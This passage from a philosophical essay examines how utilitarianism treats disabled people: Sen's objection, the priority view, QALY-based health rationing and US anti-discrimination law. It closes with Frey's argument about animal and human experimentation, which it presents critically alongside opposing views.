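Total welfare is then about 22.4, compared with 21.2 if each gets 50. The utilitarian division raises the total by about 5%, but it reduces the disabled person's welfare by more than a third, from 7.1 to 4.5. The disabled person gets less income and also less welfare from any given income.

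Sen's objection concerns people who have less welfare than others at every income and also gain less from extra income. He does not claim that disabled people generally gain less from money. Someone can have less welfare than others at every income and still gain more from extra income, in which case a utilitarian would give that person more. Sen also assumes that welfare is a fact about people's lives. If a theorist instead defined a "unit of welfare" as whatever matters equally in everyone, maximising the total would give very little guidance on how to divide resources.

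In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen had proposed the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person would have less welfare than another at every level of income, the axiom requires the best division to give that person more income. In the example, the disabled person would have to get more than 50. By 1979 Sen considered the axiom "unnecessarily demanding" as a basis for rejecting utilitarianism, because it requires a larger income for the worse-off person even if the extra money does almost nothing for them. To reject the utilitarian division, a critic only has to give some weight to being worse off. Someone who would give the disabled person 35 and the other person 65 violates the axiom but still rejects the utilitarian division.

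### Do disabled people gain less?

The legal scholar Mark Stein, who defends utilitarianism, argues that critics exaggerate how often disabled people would benefit less from extra resources. Disabilities often create needs that money can meet, and a wheelchair or hearing aid may do far more for someone who needs it than the same money would for anyone else.

Suppose instead that both people get 2√income units of welfare from ordinary spending, but a disability lowers one person's welfare by 6 units. If nothing can be done about the loss, an equal split gives the largest total, 22.3. If equipment costing 20 of the 100 units of income removes the loss, a utilitarian buys it and divides the remaining 80 equally. The disabled person then receives 60 in all, the other person receives 40, and total welfare rises to 25.3.

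Sen had already allowed for such cases, so this reply narrows his objection without answering it. Where disabled people really would benefit less, Stein does not think it unfair to give them less. Pain relief, company and a comfortable place to live can make a large difference to the welfare of people with radical cognitive disabilities, even if no spending can do much to change their condition, so Stein's reply is not as weak in their case as it may seem.

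The philosopher Richard Brandt favoured roughly equal incomes with supplements for special needs. A utilitarian can support such a rule because officials cannot measure how efficiently each person turns money into welfare, and people would have a reason to exaggerate this efficiency if doing so brought them more money. This is a good reply to Sen when applied to tax policy, but in his example the person dividing the income knows what each recipient would gain.

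The economist John Harsanyi defended the utilitarian division even for someone who has this knowledge. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. Both men asked which arrangement people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Harsanyi thought they should maximise their expected welfare. Someone with an equal chance of being the disabled person or the wizard can expect 11.2 units from the 20–80 split and 10.6 from equal shares, so by this reasoning they should choose the 20–80 split.

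Sen doubts that anyone can say what people would choose in this position. He also questions whether a prudent gamble by people who do not know who they will be can determine what people owe each other once they know.

Harsanyi also offers two cases. In one, society has a surplus that can pay either for a gifted student to study advanced mathematics or for training that might teach a man with a severe cognitive disability to tie his shoelaces. In the other, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi says Rawls's principle favours the disabled man and the cancer patient, although the resources would do "much more good" for the others. Health services that ration treatment by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) often reason in a similar way to Harsanyi.

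These cases count against giving the worst-off absolute priority. Sen also rejects such a rule, because it ignores how much people would gain or lose and how many of them there are. He also doesn't think Rawls's principle would help disabled people as much as Harsanyi supposes. Rawls measures advantage by goods such as income and rights, so a disabled person with an ordinary income would get nothing extra. The shoelace case also depends on Harsanyi's assumption that the training would bring only "minor satisfaction", but being able to dress without help might improve every day of the man's life.

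### The utility monster

In Sen's example, the disabled person's share shrinks quickly as the wizard becomes more efficient at turning income into welfare. If the wizard gets *k* times as much welfare from any income, maximizing total welfare leaves the disabled person with 100/(1 + k²) units. That is 20 units when *k* is 2, about 1 when it is 10, and about 0.01 when it is 100. The share never reaches zero, because the disabled person's first tiny amount of income always produces a large gain in welfare relative to its size.

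In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines "utility monsters" that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone else give up everything for the monsters, including their lives. Nozick finds this unacceptable.

A utilitarian can answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about Nozick's utility monster. Readers may picture a greedy person with ordinary pleasures, whereas the example requires a being whose gains exceed the losses of everyone else combined. This is a reasonable answer to Nozick, but it does not help with Sen's example, where the wizard gets only twice as much utility from a given income as the disabled person does.

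Nozick also asks whether humans are "utility devourers" with respect to animals. The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people have always respected utility monsters. But a common practice may still be wrong, and the estimates described earlier do not make humans utility monsters. The Moral Weight Project's median implies that a human's welfare range is about three times a chicken's, while neuron counts would suggest about 400 times. On either estimate, the suffering of enough chickens could outweigh a human's pleasure. Humans might one day lose out in the same way to digital minds that gained more from resources than humans do.

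### Giving priority to people who are worse off

One repair is the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are" (quoted in McMahan, *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, 1996).

To apply it, we replace each person's welfare with a number that rises more slowly as welfare increases, and maximise the sum of those numbers. Using square roots gives mild priority to the worse off, and using logarithms gives them stronger priority. The results for the original example, with 100 units of income to divide, are as follows.

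| What the rule maximises | Income: disabled person / wizard | Welfare: disabled person / wizard | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare (utilitarianism) | 20 / 80 | 4.5 / 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Sum of the square roots of welfare | 39 / 61 | 6.2 / 15.7 | 21.9 |
| Sum of the logarithms of welfare | 50 / 50 | 7.1 / 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 80 / 20 | 8.9 / 8.9 | 17.9 |

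Unlike a status weight, the extra weight that the priority view gives a person shrinks as that person's life improves. But the view is not utilitarian, because it sometimes recommends producing less total welfare. It also doesn't determine how much priority to give. Using square roots still leaves the disabled person with the smaller income, and using logarithms produces an equal split only because of the formulas chosen for this example.

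Absolute priority, the rule in the last row, is harder to defend. *Nussbaum* (Stein 2009), a critique of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, describes a problem of "insatiable entitlements". Nussbaum thinks every citizen is entitled to a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, or to come as close to it as possible. Some people will never reach the minimum, but another doctor or research project could always bring them slightly closer or improve their chances. If their claims always come before those of people above the minimum, society must keep spending even when the money does little good. With a limited priority, a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a tiny benefit to someone worse off.

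Another of Sen's cases is a problem for both utilitarianism and the priority view. A disabled person may have a cheerful disposition and so be no worse off in welfare than anyone else, despite getting less from each unit of income. Under either theory, this person would then get no extra help. Sen thinks the person may still have a claim to it, and proposes that societies also consider "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about and take part in community life. A utilitarian can reply that if being able to move about improves the person's life, the improvement is already in the sum, and if it doesn't, Sen has to explain why society should pay for it.

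### When a mouse is worse off than any human

The priority view runs into difficulty once the sum includes animals. Suppose a comfortable person has a welfare of 50, a very poor person has 10, and a contented mouse has 2. For a utilitarian, giving one unit of welfare to any of them does the same amount of good. But if we value each one's welfare by its logarithm, as a priority view might, the unit does about 20 times as much good for the mouse as for the comfortable person, and more than four times as much as for the poor one. The mouse therefore gets priority, even though its life may be going very well for a mouse.

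Shelly Kagan uses this result to argue for the hierarchical view. He finds it absurd that people might have to direct resources to mice merely because mice have less welfare. He thinks the same problem affects other principles of fair distribution, such as those that favour equality or a decent minimum for everyone. If these principles are right about humans, he argues, they can be right about animals only if animals have weaker claims. One way to account for this is to divide each being's welfare by its status before comparing them. A mouse with a welfare of 2 and a status of 0.04 would then count as having 50, the same as the comfortable person, and would get no priority.

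The argument does not apply to utilitarians who never adopted the priority view, but they still have to answer Sen's objection. Someone who adopts the priority view to answer Sen, but still weights all welfare equally, has to give the mouse priority.

They might accept this and point out that it would rarely matter much. If the best possible life for a mouse has a welfare of 2.5, nobody can give this mouse more than half a unit. This makes the implication less extreme for a single mouse, but there are so many mice that giving each of them half a unit could still take precedence over helping poor people.

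Tatjana Višak responds to the same difficulty by arguing instead that if the priority view is right, we should reject any theory of welfare that implies thriving animals are far worse off than humans. This fits her view that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it.

Ouyang regards the argument from distribution as the main support for Kagan's hierarchy and rejects the intuition it relies on. Crummett (2020), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, argues that a modified version of Kagan's reasoning would also undermine Kagan's own view. Crummett also considers a case in which women are much worse off than equally deserving men. The principles imply that we should help the women first. Many people would welcome that verdict, which follows from the same reasoning that puts the mouse first.

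### Measuring misfortune against a being's own capacities

McMahan (1996) suggests a way to keep the priority view without putting the mouse first. A contented dog has less welfare than most people, but we don't usually think it unfortunate, because it has a good life for a dog. McMahan therefore distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its "fortune", which is how well its life is going relative to some standard. He thinks priority should depend on fortune, so a thriving mouse has no special claim to resources.

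The obvious way to judge a being's fortune is against what the normal capacities of its species make possible. By this standard, a person with a radical cognitive disability is unfortunate, while a dog with similar capacities is not. McMahan rejects the standard by imagining that scientists give a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, and that brain damage later reduces its abilities to those of an ordinary chimpanzee. It seems to have suffered a serious misfortune, but the species standard implies that it is as well off as any other contented chimpanzee. McMahan adds that if such enhanced chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered ordinary ones, the species norm would rise, and ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate although nothing in their own lives had changed.

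McMahan tentatively prefers to compare a being's welfare with what its own highest capacities make possible, including capacities it was born with the potential to develop. If a stroke left the philosopher Bertrand Russell with the mind of a contented dog, he would be terribly unfortunate. But someone with a radical cognitive disability since conception never had the potential for Russell's kind of life, and may be doing well by the standard of their own capacities. McMahan concludes that the disability does not in itself make the person unfortunate, so the priority view gives them no extra claim to resources.

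Suppose two people each have a welfare of 10. One had the potential to reach 50 until a brain injury, and the other could never have reached more than 12. They have equal claims if priority depends on the level of welfare, but the first has a much stronger claim if it depends on fortune, as McMahan proposes. A utilitarian would help whichever person would gain more.

McMahan also considers claims based on equality, since people with radical cognitive disabilities have less welfare than most others. He argues that if animals fall outside principles of equality because they lack certain mental capacities, people with similar capacities must too. He limits these conclusions to people whose disability is congenital and so severe that they are almost unresponsive to their surroundings. He holds that beneficence still requires others to consider these people's interests.

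McMahan admits that he cannot answer every objection to his standard. One objection concerns two infants who will never develop further, one because of brain damage and the other because of a condition present since conception. His standard implies that only the first is unfortunate, which he concedes can seem arbitrary. To defend it, he supposes that doctors could give typical cognitive abilities to only one of them, and finds it more important to repair the damaged brain than to enhance the other. A utilitarian would disagree if both infants would gain the same amount of welfare, and the history of each condition seems a poor reason for choosing between them.

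McMahan's standard also requires a clear account of what a being has the potential to become. If a treatment could give typical abilities to an infant with a congenital disability, we might say that the infant already had the potential for them. But if a similar treatment worked on dogs, we would have to say the same of them, and every ordinary dog would count as unfortunate. McMahan wants to count only potential that is already present in a being's physical constitution, but he found no principled way to separate this from what outside help could add. Without that distinction, we cannot use his standard to determine which people are unfortunate.

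Even if McMahan is right about congenital disability, neglect is different because, as he acknowledges, it can keep people from a level of welfare that their own capacities allow. A person left in pain or alone in an understaffed institution is therefore badly off by his standard, but would still fall outside the principles of justice as he interprets them.

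## Health care rationing and the lives of disabled patients

A health service with a fixed budget has to choose between patients who would gain different amounts from treatment. The choice is similar to the one in Sen's example, except that it can determine who lives. Many services compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count an added year of life for less if a disability lowers its quality score. Critics see this as a judgement that disabled people's lives are worth less. Defenders reply that QALYs measure only how much each patient would gain.

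### How a QALY calculation ranks patients

To calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), an analyst multiplies each year of life by a score for health-related quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A treatment's benefit is the patient's QALYs with it minus those without it. Health services then compare this benefit with the cost. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales, relies largely on such comparisons when it recommends new treatments.

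Suppose two people will die without a liver transplant, and there is only one liver. Either would live for 20 years with it, one in full health and the other with paraplegia, which has a score of 0.6.

| Treatment | QALYs without it | QALYs with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant for the patient without a disability | 0 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 20 |
| Transplant for the patient with paraplegia | 0 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 12 |
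| Cure for paraplegia in someone who would live 20 years anyway | 12 | 20 | 8 |

A service that maximises QALYs gives the liver to the first patient. In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman use a similar case with a score of 0.55 and report that many people would give the two patients equal priority. Some of those people also believe that paraplegia makes life substantially worse.

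QALYs can also favour disabled patients. In an example from Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015), Karen has paraplegia and Lisa has a limp. Treatment would raise Karen's quality-of-life score from 0.50 to 0.75 for 40 years, a gain of 10 QALYs, while curing Lisa's limp would add only 2. If both treatments cost the same, Karen would have priority. But if two women with these conditions each needed a heart transplant to survive, the one with paraplegia would gain 20 QALYs and the one with a limp would gain 38.

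### Double jeopardy

In *QALYfying the value of life*, John Harris (1987) argued that rationing life-saving treatment by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) puts disabled people in "double jeopardy". An accident leaves someone with a disability, and their lower quality-of-life score then counts against them when they need treatment to stay alive. Harris had no objection to using QALYs to choose the best treatment for one patient, since that patient may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But he denied that this preference justifies letting a person who faces three such years die so that a stranger can have one healthy year. If both patients want equally strongly to go on living, he argued, ranking them by QALYs gives less weight to one patient's desire.

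Harris thought that health services should save as many lives as possible, not as many years of life. In one of his examples, six people would each gain a year from treatment, while George would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of their treatments. For the price of George's operation, a hospital could treat five of the others, but they would gain only five years between them, so maximising QALYs would mean treating George.

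He also thought that saving lives should usually come before improving them. He cited a BBC estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis, 266 through hip replacements and 1,197 through advice against smoking. A service that only maximised QALYs would therefore fund dialysis last of the three.

John and colleagues find such a strong priority for saving lives implausible, because most people would rather cure many patients of lifelong pain than extend one life by a few days. It is also unclear what counts as saving a life. A patient who needs seven procedures to survive for 20 years does not have seven times as strong a claim to treatment as a patient who needs one procedure to survive that long.

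Alan Williams, an economist who helped develop the QALY, replied to Harris that a given improvement in health has the same value whoever receives it. This view is close to Singer's equal consideration of interests. Williams and Harris both appealed to equality, but Williams applied it to benefits and Harris to people's claims to survive.

Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) defended Williams's side in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. Like Harsanyi, they asked what self-interested people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be, and argued that such people would save whoever had the most to gain. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* suggests stating the argument in terms of expected value. Someone with an equal chance of being either liver patient can expect 10 QALYs if the liver always goes to the patient who would be in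 full health, 8 if the hospital tosses a coin, and 6 if the liver always goes to the patient with paraplegia.

Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live. He added that people choosing in ignorance might also agree to something unjust, such as slavery. John and colleagues objected that the choice looks different over whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40, would live another 40 years, and have had the same health since birth. If the service always saves the patient without a disability, that patient gets 80 QALYs over a lifetime and the disabled patient gets 24. If it always saves the disabled patient, that patient gets 48 and the other gets 40. The first rule has the higher average, 52 against 44, but a cautious person might choose the second to avoid a life that is both short and difficult.

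In *Against “Saving Lives”* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that Harris confuses the worth of a person with the value of a particular extension of that person's life. Harris quoted an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a parent has one dose of a drug and two children, one dying and the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would not show equal concern, because the dying child has much more at stake. Chappell applies the same reasoning to two patients who will both die without treatment, arguing that although both would lose the rest of their lives, the one who would have had more good years would lose more.

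Chappell also denies that QALYs penalise people for being badly off. He argues that a patient's condition before treatment does not matter in itself, and that priority depends on how much the treatment would help. He accepts that patients whose quality of life would remain low are less likely to get life-extending treatment, but he blames this on the unfairness of the world rather than on the policy.

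This answers the charge that QALYs treat some people as less important, since a unit of benefit counts the same in everyone. But it does not show that the patient with paraplegia has only 12 units to gain. On a desire theory of welfare, two patients with equally strong desires to live may have the same amount at stake, whatever their health. The score may also be wrong, as Chappell allows.

### The QALY trap

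Suppose a health service accepts Harris's objection and counts both transplants as 20 QALYs. Each year with paraplegia then counts as 1.0, the highest possible score, so a cure cannot raise it and the value of curing paraplegia falls from 8 QALYs to 0. The service therefore cannot value the two rescues equally and still give the cure any value, a problem John and colleagues call the "QALY trap".

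Someone could escape the trap by denying that disability makes life worse. Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is more a difference like race or sex than a misfortune. John and colleagues find this plausible for deafness but not for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually weakens the muscles and causes an early death. A health service that accepted Barnes's view of a disability would also have less reason to fund a cure for it.

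Peter Ubel and colleagues propose treating rescue and cure as separate decisions. In the liver example, every rescue would count as 20, and a cure for someone who was not dying would still count as 8. But a single treatment that both saved and cured a patient would count as 20, while two treatments that together did the same would count as 28. The service would therefore be willing to pay more for the same benefit if it took two treatments to provide it.

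The philosopher Frances Kamm gives up the assumption that doctors can rank all the options from best to worst. John and colleagues test her proposal in an emergency room where two patients, Healthy and Unhealthy, need the same treatment to survive, and the staff can treat only one. The staff are about to toss a coin when a third patient, Needy, arrives. Needy has the same chronic condition as Unhealthy, but in Needy's case the treatment would also cure it. Under Kamm's rules, the staff send Unhealthy away and toss the coin between Healthy and Needy. If Healthy wins, Unhealthy has lost an equal chance of survival because Needy arrived, even though the staff did not treat Needy.

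Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that every scheme has a drawback of this kind. In their example, two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, will soon die of a disease unless they are treated, and a clinic can treat only one of them.

| Option | Alice | Beth | QALYs, if blindness scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 years, blind | Dies | 22.5 |
| Y | Dies | 60 years, blind | 30 |
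| Z | Dies | 35 years in full health | 35 |

Y seems better than X because Beth would gain more than Alice. Z seems better than Y because Beth prefers it and nobody else loses. But if the clinic ignores disability, X is better than Z because Alice would gain more years than Beth. These preferences form a circle, so someone who held them might pay a penny to move from X to Y, another to move to Z and a third to move back to X. They would then be back where they started, but with three pennies less.

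Beckstead and Ord also consider giving the right to treatment to whoever could gain the most years, and letting that person choose the option. Beth wins because she could gain the most years from Y, but she chooses Z. If the vial for Y breaks just before the injection, the doctor has to treat Alice instead, even though nobody was going to use it. Lotteries have similar problems. Maximising QALYs selects Z and avoids the circle, but it counts Alice's blindness against her. Beckstead and Ord do not claim to have proved that a health service should accept this, but they think the alternatives look worse.

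Davies replies in *Bursting Bubbles?* that QALYs can produce the same circle. Suppose Chris could live for 60 years while blind, and Don could live either for 55 years while blind or for 35 years in full health. If a year of blindness counts as 0.5 QALYs, these options produce 30, 27.5 and 35 QALYs. Ranked by QALYs, Don's healthy years come first, then Chris's treatment, then Don's longer life, but Don would rather have the longer life. A service that ranks by QALYs and also respects Don's choice therefore faces a circle, while one that follows QALYs alone gives him the treatment he would not choose. The conflict is therefore between patients' preferences and any official measure of benefit, whether or not the measure takes account of disability. This weakens the case for accepting discrimination, which would not remove the conflict.

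### Extra weight for people who have been worse off

John and colleagues try to escape the trap with a moderate version of the priority view. They imagine two 40-year-olds, Cecile and Roberto, who will each live another 40 years if treated. Cecile has always been in full health, and Roberto has a congenital condition with a score of 0.5.

| Choice | Cecile's lifetime QALYs | Roberto's lifetime QALYs | Total |
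|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Cecile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Treat Roberto | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Maximising QALYs would mean treating Cecile, but giving enough extra weight to the worse-off patient would lead to treating Roberto instead. John and colleagues do not make this priority absolute. They would treat Cecile if Roberto could live for only four more years, because he would gain just 2 QALYs.

John and colleagues do not say how much priority is right. Adding the square roots of lifetime QALYs still favours Cecile, by 13.4 to 12.6. Adding their logarithms, which gives more priority to patients with fewer lifetime QALYs, produces an exact tie. The tie would hold for any score above zero that Roberto might have had since birth, because treatment doubles each patient's lifetime total. Logarithms would also leave a reason to cure him, since a cure would raise his total from 40 to 60.

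The solution has two drawbacks. If treatment would both save and cure Roberto, he takes priority over Cecile, even though either would then live 40 healthy years. John and colleagues accept this because Roberto's life has been worse so far. They also accept that someone who has only recently become disabled may lose out, because that person has had as many good years as Cecile, and so gets no extra weight, but would gain less from treatment. Harris's example of double jeopardy was an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, so this solution does not help the patient he had in mind.

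A utilitarian cannot give extra weight to the welfare of the worse off as a basic principle, but may have indirect reasons to do so. Singer and colleagues conceded that favouring disadvantaged patients might make a society more compassionate and so increase total welfare. The size of any such effect is a factual question that a QALY calculation leaves out.

### Who supplies the quality scores

The liver example assumed a score of 0.6. To produce such scores, many researchers use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. They ask members of the public to rate the health states it describes. In a "time trade-off", someone who considers 12 years in full health as good as 20 years with paraplegia gives paraplegia a score of 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

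*Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health* reports that NICE requires ratings from a representative sample of the general population. The usual argument is that the public pays for health care and so should decide what it values. This is a reason to let the public set the budget, but a utilitarian needs to know how well the patients' lives go, and paying for a service does not make someone a good judge of what it is like to use a wheelchair.

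Many disabled people rate their lives much higher than others expect, a finding known as the "disability paradox". Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. It also cites an earlier study in which more than 70% of stroke survivors, most of whom still had some disability, called their health good or excellent. These percentages cannot be converted into QALY scores, but they are hard to reconcile with a general assumption that disabled people's lives go badly.

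People might use the rating scale differently. Someone who rates their health 7 out of 10 may be comparing themselves with others of the same age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* finds that this cannot explain most of the gap. People without a disability also tend to focus on what they would lose and underestimate how well they would adapt. Not everyone adapts, though. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which some people's well-being declined over the long term after they became disabled. People disabled since birth tend to adapt better than those who become disabled later.

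Using disabled people's own ratings would reduce their disadvantage in life-saving decisions, but it would also make cures seem less valuable. If the score for paraplegia rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the transplant would produce 18 QALYs instead of 12, and the cure would produce 2 instead of 8. John and colleagues regard this as appropriate, because they think preventing or curing a condition should have lower priority for funding if the condition does little to reduce people's quality of life.

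In some surveys, members of the public rate severe conditions below zero, meaning "worse than dead". At a score of −0.1, 20 more years of life count as a loss of 2 QALYs, so a treatment that saves the patient seems to do harm. Schneider (2021) objects in *The QALY is ableist* that patients in these states usually consider their lives well worth living.

### Patients who cannot rate their own lives

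People with radical cognitive disabilities may be unable to answer such questions, so others have to judge for them. The EQ-5D is a poor guide here because three of its five topics concern what someone can do, so a person who cannot walk or wash without help gets a low score even if they are comfortable and content. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* also warns against inferring a change in well-being from a change in health.

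Carers who know the person well can record signs of pleasure, pain and fear over several weeks, and doctors can check whether pain relief changes the person's behaviour. Carers may project their own feelings about disability onto the person, so it helps to ask several people and compare their answers with the records. Some patients who are aware but cannot move or speak might be able to answer simple questions through brain recordings. However, the study of brain-injured patients showed that a failure to respond is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

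Even after careful observation, the patient's quality score might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Twenty more years of life would then be worth 6 to 18 QALYs, compared with 20 for a patient in full health. Better evidence could narrow this gap but not reverse it, because no score can exceed 1. One response is to exclude quality scores from life-saving decisions, and US law has moved in this direction.

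### What US law prohibits

Oregon tried to use QALYs to set priorities in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush rejected the plan as a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, defended the decision in a letter to the *New York Times* under the heading "Oregon Health Plan Is Unfair to the Disabled".

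The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limits how the federal government can use measures such as QALYs. PIPC (2026), a coalition that campaigns against QALYs, quotes the main provisions. In Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, the health secretary may not use comparative research in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life "as of lower value" than extending a nondisabled person's. The secretary also may not use QALYs as a threshold for what Medicare covers or pays. The act also bars the research institute it created from using a cost per QALY to decide which care to recommend. These provisions do not directly prevent private insurers from using QALYs.

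A broader 2024 rule covers organisations funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. It implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Section 84.57 of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), prohibits the organisations it covers from denying disabled people a service, or an equal opportunity to receive one, by using a method that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". So a hospital could not use the scores of 20 and 12 to decide who gets the liver. But the text does not mention improvements in quality of life, so it seems to allow a measure that gives 8 QALYs to a cure.

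The ban on discounting life extension in Section 84.57 appears to have remained in force in early December 2026, after two changes to other parts of the Section 504 regulations. On September 23 a federal court in Texas struck down requirements to serve disabled people in the community, where appropriate, instead of in institutions. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list Section 84.57 among the main provisions removed, and Hess (2026), in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions*, reports that the order affects only certain parts of the 2024 rule. On October 30 the department issued a rule that excludes gender dysphoria "not resulting from physical impairments" from the definition of disability (Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund [DREDF], 2026). This rule may reduce the number of people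 who can rely on Section 84.57, but it does not repeal the section.

The indirect use of QALYs is also disputed. Under a proposed Medicare scheme called GLOBE, drug companies would pay rebates based partly on prices in 19 other countries. PIPC cites an analysis finding that 18 of these countries refer to QALYs, and argues that the scheme would bring their judgements into Medicare in violation of the Affordable Care Act. The act clearly forbids Medicare to use its own QALY threshold, but it is less clear whether it forbids Medicare to copy a price that another country negotiated using one.

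### Counting every added year equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, also calculates the "equal value of life years gained". This measure counts each added year in full, whatever the patient's health. Suppose a drug costs $120,000 and gives people with a disability five more years at a quality-of-life score of 0.6. It produces 3 QALYs at $40,000 each, or 5 equal-value years at $24,000 each. An insurer that pays up to $30,000 per unit would reject the drug if it used QALYs but accept it if it used equal-value years.

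DREDF's *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) objects that the alternative, equal-value years, gives no value to improvements in quality of life. It would count both liver transplants as 20 and the cure for paraplegia as 0, so an insurer that used it would fall into the QALY trap. DREDF's example is Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug that helps people live longer and breathe more easily. DREDF argues that QALYs undervalue the extra years because the public gives reduced lung function a low score, and that equal-value years leave out the easier breathing.

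ICER reports the two measures separately. An insurer could combine them by counting every added year as 1 and using quality scores only for years that the patient would have lived anyway. A transplant would then count as 20 for either patient, and a cure for someone who was not dying would count as 8. But this is Ubel's proposal in another form and has the same flaw. A drug that both saved and cured a dying patient would count as 20, while a rescue followed by a separate cure would count as 28.

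## When the sum favours sacrificing a less capable being

A health service that ranks patients by QALYs may let a disabled person die because someone else would gain more from treatment. Critics think utilitarians must also accept deliberately harming one being to benefit others, which they consider worse. With several possible victims, total welfare tends to be highest when the harm falls on whoever has the least to lose. The philosopher R. G. Frey, himself a utilitarian, argued in 1983 that anyone who defends painful experiments on animals should be prepared to accept some on human beings.

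### Who has the least to lose

The charge rests on two claims. The first is that harms and benefits can be added up across individuals, so that one person's pain can be worth another's pleasure. *Lives in the Balance* lists this assumption among the defining features of utilitarianism. The second, which Frey (1997) held in *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, is that a life's value depends on its quality, and its quality on its richness. If both claims are true, the less rich a life is, the smaller the benefit to others that would justify ending it.

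Suppose researchers need one subject for an experiment that could lead to a treatment worth 1,000 units of welfare. The experiment has a 40% chance of success with a human subject but a 10% chance with a monkey, because results from monkeys often do not carry over to humans. These figures are invented, and the example rests on Frey's assumption that a person with a radical cognitive disability has less future welfare to lose than a typical adult.

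| Subject | Pain | Future welfare lost if the subject dies | Expected benefit | Net gain if the subject dies | Net gain if the subject survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 10 | 300 | 400 | +90 | +390 |
| Person with a radical cognitive disability | 10 | 120 | 400 | +270 | +390 |
| Monkey | 10 | 60 | 100 | +30 | +90 |

If the experiment kills its subject, the total is higher when researchers use the disabled person. If the subject survives, the total is the same whichever person they use, because both feel the same pain, so a utilitarian who counts equal welfare equally has no reason to inflict pain on people with limited capacities rather than on anyone else. The charge that utilitarianism favours sacrificing less capable beings is strongest when the harm is death, or when the sum gives their pain less weight because of their status.

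The figure of 120 can also be disputed. On a hedonist view, someone who enjoys music, food and company every day may have as much welfare ahead of them as a typical adult. The figure is easier to defend on a theory that gives great weight to achievement or complex thought. But hedonism is open to a similar objection about other people, since the total would favour sacrificing whoever had the fewest good years left, whatever their abilities.

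Killing any subject in the table, even the typical adult, produces a net gain. A utilitarian would therefore have to approve of killing the typical adult if no other subject were available.

### Frey's three options

In *Vivisection, morals and medicine* (1983), Frey addressed people who think that the benefits of research can justify painful experiments on animals. His argument has five steps:

1. Some painful experiments on animals are justified by their benefits.
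2. Experiments on humans could produce the same benefits, often more reliably, since most of this research aims to help humans and animals differ from them.
3. If researchers may use animals but not humans, something must make human lives more valuable.
4. Frey does not appeal to religion, so he looks for the difference in the greater richness of human lives.
5. Some human lives are less rich than some animals' lives.

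This applies the argument from species overlap to laboratories, and it leaves three options. People can reject the first step and oppose painful animal experiments. They can accept that a large enough benefit would justify some painful experiments on human beings whose quality of life is low enough. Or they can explain why all human beings, however low their quality of life, should be exempt from such experiments when animals are not.

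Frey could not find a satisfactory explanation and accepted the second option with what he called "great reluctance". In 1983 he argued that experiments on some humans would be as justified as experiments on animals. By 1997 he held that consistency requires researchers to choose humans with a low quality of life before animals with a higher one.

"Low quality of life" can describe a person with typical abilities who is in constant pain, or a comfortable and cheerful person with a radical cognitive disability. If richness determines quality, Frey's argument applies to the second person, even though that person may enjoy life more. A low quality of life is also a reason to help someone, and a utilitarian who compares only the possible subjects of an experiment leaves out the option of improving their lives.

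The journal that published Frey's article also printed replies. The philosopher T. L. Sprigge (1983) wrote as an antivivisectionist in *Vivisection, morals, medicine*. That position avoids the dilemma by rejecting its first step. Thomas, a later opponent of animal experiments quoted in *Pain, vivisection, and the value of life*, argues that researchers should respect consent and, where a subject cannot consent, consider the subject's best interests. He concludes that a severely painful experiment is equally immoral whether its subject is an animal or a person.

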